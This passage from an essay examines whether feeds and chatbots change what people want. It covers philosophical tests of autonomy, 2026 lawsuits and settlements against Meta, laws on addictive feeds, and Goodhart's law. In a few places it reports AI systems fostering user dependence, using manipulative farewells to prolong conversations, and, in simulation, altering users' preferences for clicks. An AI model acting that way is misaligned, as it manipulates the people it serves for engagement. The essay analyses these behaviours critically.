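Music is much cheaper to generate. On the streaming service Deezer, fully generated tracks make up a large share of new uploads but only a small share of plays. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners seldom come across them by chance. Most of the tracks also differ from Ponce's images in that nobody refined them against the listener's responses. Deezer's experience shows that a large supply of cheap content does not attract an audience by itself, but it provides little evidence about content that a system has optimised for one listener.

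OpenAI has said that it does not want to build that kind of system. When it launched Sora, it said it was not optimising the feed for time spent. After the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI later committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Those tests still measure how much people use a new model and how they rate it. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but a company would have to measure it by asking people whose expectations the chatbot may already have changed.

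Outsiders cannot easily check such promises, but they can test how the models behave. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 leading models, released between 2023 and 2025, on how much their responses encouraged a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

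## Whether a preference shaped by an engineered stimulus is still a person's own

A company that asks users about long-term satisfaction has to decide how to interpret the answer of a user who is satisfied because the product changed what she wants. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them.

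Philosophers developed their tests of autonomy with addicts, hypnotists and oppressed wives in mind. Three people based on earlier evidence show how the tests apply to engineered products. A man has eaten salty food all his life and finds low-salt soup bland. A slot-machine player, like Schüll's Mollie, wants to keep playing to stay in the machine zone. A woman switches on X's algorithm and seven weeks later ranks crime second among her political priorities, when it used to be fifth. (Her shift is invented, and much larger than the average one in the experiment.)

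### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. It depends on what he called a second-order volition, wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain this with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

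Frankfurt imagined addicts who differ only in their attitude to their craving. The unwilling addict doesn't want to act on the craving, so he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is delighted to have it. He would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, so his will isn't free, but Frankfurt held that he still takes the drug of his own free will. Frankfurt called an addict who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on a "wanton". *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends the contrast by arguing that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls what he does, but they differ in whether the action expresses who they are.

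The slot player could be like any of these addicts. By Frankfurt's test, her desire to play is not her own if she has asked the casino to bar her and then sneaks back in, but it is if she gladly arranges her week around the machine. The man who likes salt probably has no view about how much he wants to like it, at least until a doctor warns him about his blood pressure. The X user passes the test most easily. People who rank crime highly usually believe that it matters, so she is unlikely to wish she cared about it less. Yet critics of feeds worry more about people like her than about people who like salty soup.

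She may pass the test so easily because the feed has also shaped the judgement she uses to approve of her priorities. Adding a third-order desire to check the second would raise the same doubt. It is also not obvious that higher-order desires deserve more authority. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she weren't reluctant. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Colburn (2011) uses this case in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* to argue that an endorsement needs as much scrutiny as the desire it endorses.

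Disapproving of a preference doesn't settle whether it is a person's own. A lazy man may dislike his laziness, but it is still his. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection. They also say that a weak second-order preference (a preference about one's own preferences) shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one.

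### How the want arose

John Christman proposed looking at a desire's history as well as the person's present attitude to it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in simpler words are:

1. The person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
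3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The man who likes salt probably passes, since few people would have resisted their family's cooking. The slot player might well have resisted if she had understood how the machine presents losses as wins.

An X user who would object to being influenced by her feed can't tell whether it has changed her. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised the share of users who thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable from 20 to 25 per cent. If the algorithm moved nobody the other way, about four in five of the people who held this opinion after switching would have held it anyway. None of them could find out by introspection whether they were among those the algorithm had changed.

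Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admitted two other weaknesses. What someone would have done if she had paid attention may depend on irrelevant accidents. People can also value something but reject how they acquired it, as in his example of a person who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the teacher who taught it.

Alfred Mele proposed a stricter account of which histories undermine autonomy. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* describes Mele's thought experiment about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves working long hours, while Beth prefers a more rounded life. Their dean has Beth's brain secretly altered so that her values match Ann's. The two now have the same desires and endorse them equally, but only Ann acquired hers in her own way.

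On Mele's account, Beth's new desire isn't autonomous because it meets four conditions. An outside force instilled it without engaging her capacity for critical judgement. She is practically unable to get rid of or weaken it. She didn't arrange this herself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew keep him on board. And she has no other desires of her own that would lead her to endorse it.

People rarely acquire a taste for salt through critical judgement, but those on low-salt diets lost much of that taste in about three months. The man could lose his too, so it does not meet the second condition, and Mele would not count it against his autonomy. But if he can't get through the unpleasant first weeks of a diet, he may be unable to lose the taste in practice.

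The slot player's desire to play could meet all four conditions if she can't stop. But if she had long wanted to escape her worries, that older desire might support her playing, in which case the fourth condition would not hold.

The X user read the posts and thought about them, so the feed did not bypass her judgement as the dean bypassed Beth's. Her case is closer to one in which the dean secretly chose which articles reached Beth's desk. Mele's conditions would probably not rule out the resulting preference as Beth's own, even if she would have been furious to learn about the selection.

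Killmister objects that Mele's conditions rule out too much. Children learn from adults to respect evidence and reasons before they can judge whether they should. Most people can't later shed this respect, and any endorsement of it relies on the same early training. Mele's account would therefore count the attitudes that make autonomy possible as obstacles to autonomy.

### Adapting to what is available

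In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why society should aim to satisfy people's wants if circumstances have shaped those wants. A fox decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive, and distinguished them from those people form by deliberately training themselves to be content with what they can get.

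Elster's fox stops wanting grapes it cannot reach, whereas engineered stimuli usually create a desire for something always available, as they do in the slot player. According to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, Elster also put desires that someone else induces by manipulation in a separate category. His theory therefore has little direct bearing on the slot player or the X user.

The idea of adaptive preferences fits salt better, since tastes for salt adjust to whatever food is available. Elster thought adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change. For example, someone might prefer the city while living there and the country after moving. Changes that come from learning, he thought, tend to last. This conflicts with Mele's second condition, because Elster treats easy reversal as a sign that a taste is adaptive, while Mele treats it as a reason to think the taste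 is compatible with autonomy.

Nussbaum argues that adapting to one's circumstances is often sensible, as when she gave up her childhood dream of being the best opera singer in the world, or when a short man gives up his dream of playing professional basketball. She thinks adaptation becomes objectionable when people stop wanting something they have a right to, such as adequate food or safety from violence. The economist Amartya Sen's favourite evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. The widows were especially deprived, so their contentment was a poor guide to how well they were living.

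Identifying such cases requires a theory of which goods are central to a human life, and Nussbaum offers one. She developed it for choosing basic political principles, not for judging personal tastes, such as a taste in soup. She also wants to protect people's ability to have these goods, whether or not they use it. A player who could leave the machine and look after her health, but prefers to play, would therefore concern Nussbaum less than one who no longer could. The X user still has her political liberties and is using them.

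Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences, including some that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes. He thinks such a preference can be rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he specifies that the person should reflect on both what they prefer and how they came to prefer it. This test is more demanding than Frankfurt's, but it still relies on the person's present judgement, so a person could pass it even if the feed had changed that judgement too.

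### Hidden influence

Colburn thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because their real explanation has to stay hidden. He calls an influence covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. In his example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting some. They believe they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the frames, they would either find their own reasons for wanting it or see the desire as an alien craving. In either case, the frames alone would no longer explain a sincere preference.

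By this standard, much engineering isn't covert. People's taste for salt adjusts whether or not they know it. Schüll's players described the machine zone to her in detail and kept playing. Disguised losses are a better candidate for covert influence, since the winning tune makes them harder to recognise. But a player who recognises them may still want to play.

Bruckner denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. He suspects that Colburn's discussion confuses what caused a preference with what justifies it. A hidden frame may have made someone want ice cream, but they still have a good reason to want it, because ice cream is nice. Similarly, the X user's new concern about crime might be well founded even if an algorithm prompted it, and she could check it against the crime figures.

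Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Hidden influence that exploits no such weakness does not meet this definition. They had argued in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to decide.

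The definition fits slot machines well, and a modern machine arguably meets even its requirement of information technology. A player can't see how the computer assigns numbers to stopping places on the reels, and the winning tune played after a loss exploits her tendency to treat the loss as a win. The definition doesn't fit salty soup well, because the salt is easy to taste and usually listed on the label.

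X's algorithm is harder to classify. The company published the algorithm's weights in 2023, but few users could have used them to work out why they saw a particular post. The algorithm predicted engagement, and no one has shown that it targeted weaknesses in users' political judgement. Some posts may have worked by provoking anger, and others by giving users a good argument they hadn't heard.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin think it can succeed even when people know about it and understand how it works. If they are right, it would be easier to call an openly tempting feed manipulative.

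Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulative technology does not automatically reduce autonomy, so anyone who claims it does needs to test that claim empirically. For example, the companion chatbots that delayed people's goodbyes influenced what those people did without changing what they wanted.

### Whose verdict counts

Suppose the X user approves of her new priorities but would have objected beforehand had she known about them. Her approval alone doesn't show that the priorities are her own, because a sufficiently thorough influence would also make her approve of them. Her earlier objection doesn't settle the question either, because growing up can involve adopting priorities a person would once have rejected.

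The philosopher L. A. Paul examined a version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). One of her examples is having a first child. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. Her present preferences may not last, and she can't consult her future ones because she doesn't yet know what they are. Paul suggests that she could decide based on whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

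This advice helps someone who knows she is making a momentous choice. The X user pressed a button to change her feed and had no reason to think about who she might become. She also changed gradually, so she never faced a decision about it.

Richard Pettigrew's proposal also covers smaller changes. He suggests that people choose on behalf of all their selves, by taking a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each option. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves*, he says that future selves' values should count because present decisions affect those selves, though people may be permitted to give their present values slightly more weight. Past selves may also have a claim, because their sacrifices helped put the present self where she is.

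Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is choosing between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Each self rates both options out of 10, and the future rating for each feed comes from the person she would become by using it:

| Self | Weight | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Present | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Future | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Weighted average** | | **6.2** | **5.3** |

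She should keep the chronological feed. But if the weights were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the averages would be 6.1 and 6.4, and she should switch.

The ratings present a difficulty as well as the weights. The algorithmic feed does well in the bottom row because it would turn her into someone who likes it. Using that rating unadjusted would reward a company for making its users easier to please. We could give less weight to a future self whose values came from manipulation, but we would first need a separate test for manipulation.

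Sometimes the earlier and later selves share a standard for judging the change. A person starting a low-salt diet dislikes the food, and a few months later prefers it. If she wanted to protect her health at both times, both selves can approve of the change. Similarly, if the X user has always wanted her priorities to reflect the facts, she can ask whether the posts that changed them were true. This helps less if she has come to care more about public order for its own sake, because she can't work out from accurate crime figures how much it should matter.

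### No untouched self to return to

Everyone's wants have outside causes, as Hayek argued against Galbraith, yet talk of corrupted preferences seems to assume that people have some uncorrupted set of wants. Killmister develops the point with the example of a woman who owes all her beliefs and values to indoctrination. Either they are now part of who she is, or there must be a true self beneath them that society never touched. Killmister accepts the first option, and would add other conditions to explain why the woman might still lack autonomy.

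The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that laws and institutions also shape preferences. For example, people tend to value an object more once they own it, so what they want depends partly on how the law assigns ownership. Social media has no neutral starting point either. A chronological feed favours people who post often, so anyone who used one before switching to an algorithmic feed had already seen a selection of opinions skewed towards frequent posters.

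This is a good objection to anyone who wants to restore people's natural preferences. But critics who say a person's values have been corrupted can appeal to that person's own standard, wherever it came from. A man who valued his friendships and now neglects them for a slot machine has such a standard, even though other people taught him to value friendship. The objection is more serious when the standard has changed too. Critics can reply in three ways.

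Outside causes of a preference differ in how they work. Some give a person reasons she can assess, while others bypass her judgement. A friend's argument leaves her able to disagree, but a secret operation on her brain does not. Childhood education is a difficult case for this distinction, as Killmister's objection to Mele shows. The distinction works better for adults who can already assess reasons, but even then, a feed that shows someone only sound arguments for one side is hard to classify.

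Another reply appeals to reversibility, but how easily a person can give up a want tells us more about how much harm it can do than about whether it is her own. If she can give it up easily, she has less reason to complain of being trapped by it. Parents can't shed their love for their children, as Killmister points out, and few people would call that love alien. A passing craving may be easy to shed and still feel like an intrusion.

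Critics can appeal to informed acceptance, which means telling people how a product would change them and asking whether they agree to it. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should do this before showing someone an item likely to change her preferences. They compare it to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. They also suggest that a system could show users the tastes it has inferred, so that a man who has watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether he wants to be treated as a fan.

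Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what to want from preferences about how one's wants may change. A woman might be happy to become a jazz fan by hearing good jazz, but not through subliminal messages. A recommender based only on her preference about the result would not account for her preference about the method.

This kind of consent would be hard to obtain, because the system would have to predict how each item would change each user. Most single posts probably change people too little to justify a warning, though thousands together might have a large effect. Asking a user once, before she opens an account, would avoid constant warnings and record a judgement that the feed had not yet shaped. Her family, school and friends would have shaped that judgement, but it only needs to predate the feed for her to compare what she wanted before and after using the feed.

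### Where the tests agree

Applied to the three people, the tests give these results:

| Test | Man who likes salt | Slot player | X user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the want (Frankfurt) | No view, unless his health is at risk | Depends on the player | Yes |
| Would accept its history (Christman) | Probably | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Free of compulsion (Mele) | Yes, if he can change his diet | Depends whether she can stop | Probably |
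| Free of adaptation (Elster) | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Keeps access to central goods (Nussbaum) | Yes | Depends whether she can stop | Yes |
| Free of manipulation (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | Disputed |

By most of the tests, the man's taste for salt is his own, and Elster's doubt would apply to a taste for almost any cuisine. A player's wish to gamble fails most of the tests if she hates it, would have rejected the way it formed and can't stop. The exception is the adaptation test, which concerns a different problem.

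Frankfurt and Nussbaum would disagree about a player who can't stop and doesn't want to. Frankfurt would say that she plays of her own free will, while Nussbaum would object that she has lost the ability to live otherwise. Learning more about her would not settle this, because they disagree about whether her approval of her own playing is enough.

More evidence could settle much of the dispute about the X user. Researchers could find out whether the posts that influenced her were accurate, whether they changed her priorities by informing her or by making her angry, and whether people like her accept the change once they understand how the feed selected those posts. If the posts were accurate and informative and she accepted the change, her new priorities would count as her own under Christman's test and the manipulation test, as they already do under the others. If the posts were misleading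 and she rejected their influence, her approval of those priorities would be the main remaining reason to consider them her own.

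## How courts and legislatures treat addictive design

A user who sued X for changing her political priorities would first have to show that the company had injured her, and American courts don't usually compensate people for that kind of change. Lawsuits over compulsive use, depression and false assurances of safety have been much more successful. In 2026 they led to two jury verdicts against Meta and a settlement worth up to $17 billion.

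### Blaming the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl becomes ill after seeing hundreds of Instagram posts that praise starvation and sues Meta for carrying them, Meta can usually get the case dismissed. She has a better chance if she sues over notifications that kept waking her at two in the morning, because Meta designed the notifications and they would have woken her regardless of their content.

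The First Amendment gives companies a second defence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that it protects a platform's choices about which posts to show and how to arrange them. To get around Section 230, plaintiffs have to present a feature as the company's own work, but that makes it easier for the company to call the feature its own speech. Plaintiffs can challenge autoplay fairly safely because it works the same way whatever the video is about, but ranking is much harder to challenge because it consists of choosing posts.

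However, the Supreme Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by predicted clicks and replies would come close to this. A company that applied no editorial standards might therefore have a weaker free-speech defence than one that did.

Judges have drawn the line between design and content in different places. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the states' case against Meta, held in 2024 that Section 230 barred the states' unfairness claims over some features but not others. She let much of their deception case continue. Deception claims avoid Section 230 more easily because a company's statements about its own safety are not user posts. In the Los Angeles state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl was more receptive to the design theory. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google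 Liable for Teen Addiction* that she rejected the Section 230 and First Amendment arguments of all four companies before her in November 2025.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state targeted Meta's conduct in designing its products and deliberately avoided suing it as a publisher. The state alleged that Meta called its platforms safe despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts, that its algorithms steered children towards sexual material and predatory adults, and that features built for engagement harmed children's mental health. Meta replied that it designs its apps to connect friends and family and had been open about the difficulty of removing harmful users.

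The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports that $420 million of this second award will pay for treatment for young people. Biedscheid also ordered five years of changes, including time limits for minors and no overnight notifications. Meta said it would appeal.

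Much of the New Mexico case concerned sexual exploitation and deception, so the Los Angeles case is a better test of whether jurors accept that a feed can be addictive. A young woman known as K.G.M. claimed that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and caused depression and anxiety. The judge told jurors not to consider the content she had watched. Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified.

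Meta and Google blamed other things in K.G.M.'s life. Goldman (2026) notes in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that she had been through a good deal of trauma, and that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope with it. Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, expects most other plaintiffs to have similar histories. A non-unanimous jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70 per cent share is $4.2 million and Google's share is $1.8 million.

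In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Her finding means that the jury had enough evidence to reach its verdict, but another jury could still disagree, and an appeal court can decide the legal questions about Section 230 and free speech afresh. Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

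K.G.M.'s case was the first of several bellwethers, test cases that help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. No other Los Angeles bellwether has reached a verdict. In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other defendants had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). At the end of October Meta settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi during jury selection. Two days later Snap settled with her and a second plaintiff, which ended that trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

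### What Meta agreed to change

The federal trial of the states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and lasted little more than a week. Meta then settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers quickly approved the deal. Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, or $1.2 billion a year, which is about 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue. It will owe roughly $5 billion more only if its main rivals accept similar restrictions and payments.

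News reports described a "hard cap" on children's daily use. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the cap is a default that a parent can lift but a teenager can't. These are the main terms for users under 18:

- **Daily limit:** two hours, falling to one if rivals join.
- **Night block:** midnight to 6 a.m., widening to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals join. A parent can lift this too.
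- **Notifications:** off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year.
- **Likes:** no display of how many likes or reactions a post has.
- **Feed:** the option of one that isn't personalised.

The two hours cover Instagram and Facebook combined, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026). An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

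Most of these terms treat heavy use as a problem of self-control. They resemble the time limits in *Digital Addiction*, except that people in that study chose their own limits. Much of the time participants saved went to other apps. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) likewise argues that teenagers whose time on one app is limited move to another. That is a fair reason to bind every platform, though Meta would also benefit from restrictions on its competitors.

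Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok soon made a similar arrangement with Alabama. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle, and it will make product changes that Keller considers weaker than Meta's.

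The settlement changes much less about what the feed shows. Teenagers can ask for a feed that isn't personalised, but the engagement-ranked one remains the default, and infinite scroll stays. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (*Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026) that a teenager might put the phone down at the limit and still be distressed, because the design leaves them craving more.

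Florida refused to join Meta's teen social media settlement and is still suing, while Texas made its own $1 billion deal. The settlement does not affect the claims of individuals and school districts in the federal litigation (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

### Laws on feeds and chatbots

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. Both define such a feed roughly as one that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions, and both require a parent's consent before a platform can show one to a child. Neither law requires proof that a particular feed is addictive, so the definition could cover personalised maths lessons but would exclude an endless chronological feed. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules,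 which she published in draft in September 2025.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, declined to block the restriction on personalised feeds. The court reasoned that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how its algorithm works, and that NetChoice had not shown the restriction was unconstitutional for feeds in general. It did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because this was not the least restrictive way to protect their mental health.

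Meta has now promised to hide those counts anyway. A critic writing for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, calls this an "end run around the Constitution", because the states are getting by agreement what a court would not let California require. IAPP's *A view from DC* replies that the same First Amendment objections don't apply to a voluntary agreement. It gives the example of Virginia's one-hour daily limit on covered apps, a law that a court blocked. The reply is strong on Meta's own rights, since a company may give up a defence to end a lawsuit. But teenagers who want to see like counts did not agree to the deal, and Keller points out that they had no real opportunity to challenge it.

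Newer, narrower laws cover companion chatbots. Since November 2025 New York has required chatbot makers to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. A California law in force since January 2026 has similar rules and also requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. An early version of the California bill would have stopped chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that provision. The final law has no general ban on designs that prolong conversations, such as the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. States may go further. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told reporters that chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

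### Regulating risk in Europe

The European Commission doesn't have to separate design from content when it enforces the Digital Services Act. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user, an option American teenagers on Instagram are getting through a lawsuit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

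In February 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. It said that constantly rewarding people with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and can put them into a kind of "autopilot". It also said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend in the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll. In July it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Companies can inspect the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

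Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that in November the Commission also objected to a "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommendations, which risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

A rabbit hole might change a user's preferences. A boy who watches one video about dieting and is then shown more extreme ones for a month may come to want them. Or he may already have been anxious about his weight, and the feed showed him more of what he would have searched for. The Commission's concern covers both cases, because he sees harmful videos in each.

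The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces more directly. It could apply to many services too small to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act.

### Is it addiction?

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts depend on an idea of addiction that experts reject. The two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, include gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that he distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use".

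The lack of a clinical diagnosis for heavy scrolling weakens any claim that it is a disease like alcoholism, but it weakens a lawsuit less. K.G.M. had to persuade a jury that negligent design was a substantial cause of her injuries, and a plaintiff can prove that without a diagnosis of addiction, just as someone injured on a badly designed staircase can. The evidence that people use apps more than they plan to doesn't depend on a diagnosis either.

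Causation is harder to prove. The trials in which people left Facebook or Instagram found only slight average improvements in mood, so they offer little support for the claim that feeds caused a general decline in young people's mental health. But they mostly studied adults for a few weeks, and an average can't show whether a feed seriously harmed a particular plaintiff. Jurors had to decide that from her own history, and Goldman's point about trauma shows how uncertain that judgement can be.

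### Is it speech?

Goldman also calls the line between design and content "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and its design is a set of decisions about how to present them. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* quotes his fear that plaintiffs will now always complain about design and so always escape Section 230. Other critics worry that the same reasoning could extend to newspapers, since their websites also use notifications and recommended articles, and upsetting news can be bad for people too.

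EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in landmark social media addiction case* that companies have stretched Section 230 and the First Amendment to avoid responsibility for their own conduct. EPIC is right that some conduct is easy to separate from speech. For example, a rule against notifications at 3 a.m. applies whether the notification is for a friend's message or a video of a riot.

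For other features, such as infinite scroll, content and design may both contribute to harm. Infinite scroll through blank posts would hold nobody's attention, so content must be part of the cause. Design can still matter, just as a slot machine's payout schedule can be harmful even though few people would keep playing if it never paid out. A researcher could separate the two influences by giving people the same posts with and without infinite scroll and comparing how long they stayed and how they felt about it afterwards. This wouldn't work for ranking, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. Courts therefore have most reason to protect ranking, which is also the feature most likely to change what people want.

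### The harm that is missing

Plaintiffs and officials have described the harm in these ways:

| Case or law | Compulsion | Injury to health | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Addiction | Depression, anxiety | None central |
| New Mexico | Addictive design | Children's mental health | Exploitation, deception |
| The states' federal case | Compulsive use | Mental and physical harm | Deception, misuse of children's data |
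| Commission and TikTok | Compulsive use | Physical and mental well-being | Exposure to harmful content |
| New York and California feed laws | Addictive feeds | Minors' mental health | None central |

None of them treats a change in what people want as an injury in itself. K.G.M.'s claim comes closest, since an addict has usually acquired a craving, but she sought damages for her suffering. If Instagram had left her happy and healthy but interested in nothing else, she would probably have had no grounds to sue.

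Part of the reason is practical. People who are content with their new wants have no reason to sue, and those who aren't would have to prove that the feed changed them, which they may not know themselves. A court would also need a standard for judging the new want worse than the old one, and no expert can testify that a person now cares too little about poetry in the way a doctor can testify about depression.

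In the United States, the First Amendment also raises an objection of principle. It generally stops the government from punishing speech for being persuasive, and persuading people to want different things is one of the main purposes of speech. A plaintiff who argued that a feed had made her more conservative would be asking a court to punish speech on almost exactly that ground.

A few older doctrines do deal with changes in what a person wants. A court can set aside a will if someone used undue influence to substitute their own wishes for those of the person who made it. A handful of American states, including North Carolina, still let an abandoned husband or wife sue the person who alienated their spouse's affections. The lawsuit compensates the abandoned spouse but provides no remedy for the one whose feelings changed.

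European law comes somewhat closer. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes significant harm or is likely to. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks including effects on public debate and elections. That could cover a feed that shifts the opinions of millions of people, although the Commission's findings on addictive design are based on risks to health.

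The remedies target the harms that plaintiffs and regulators allege. A daily limit reduces the time a teenager spends on a feed, and hiding likes removes a score that she might otherwise adopt in place of her own values. The unpersonalised feed is the remedy most relevant to her later tastes and opinions, but she has to ask for it. Switching off X's algorithm also had no detectable effect on the politics of people already used to it.

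## Whether today's feeds are a mild case of what superhuman optimisation would do

The two-hour limit in Meta's settlement deals with feeds as they are now. The most alarming version of the corruption view treats those feeds as an early warning about much stronger systems. It rests on three premises:

1. Present systems change what people want, and not only what they choose.
2. They do so because optimisation rewards it.
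3. The effect grows with the optimiser's power, and human resistance doesn't stop it.

The evidence for the first two premises is incomplete. X's algorithm shifted some opinions, and a month with a warm chatbot left people wanting more of it, but no experiment has shown that a feed caused a lasting change in anyone's values. Simulated systems learn to change simulated users when that gets more clicks, but nobody has shown that a live platform's system does this. If either premise is false, superhuman systems might still change people, but today's feeds would be poor evidence that they will. The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns systems stronger than any that researchers have tried on people.

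### When a measure stops tracking its goal

The usual argument for the third premise starts from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the extremal form, a measure tracks the goal well across ordinary options but can stop tracking it at the extremes a strong search reaches. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk.

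Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed gives each video a score M, and that the video's true value to the viewer is

G = M − M³/1000

Most videos score between 1 and 5.

| Score M | True value G |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 12.2 |
| 30 | 3.0 |
| 40 | −24.0 |

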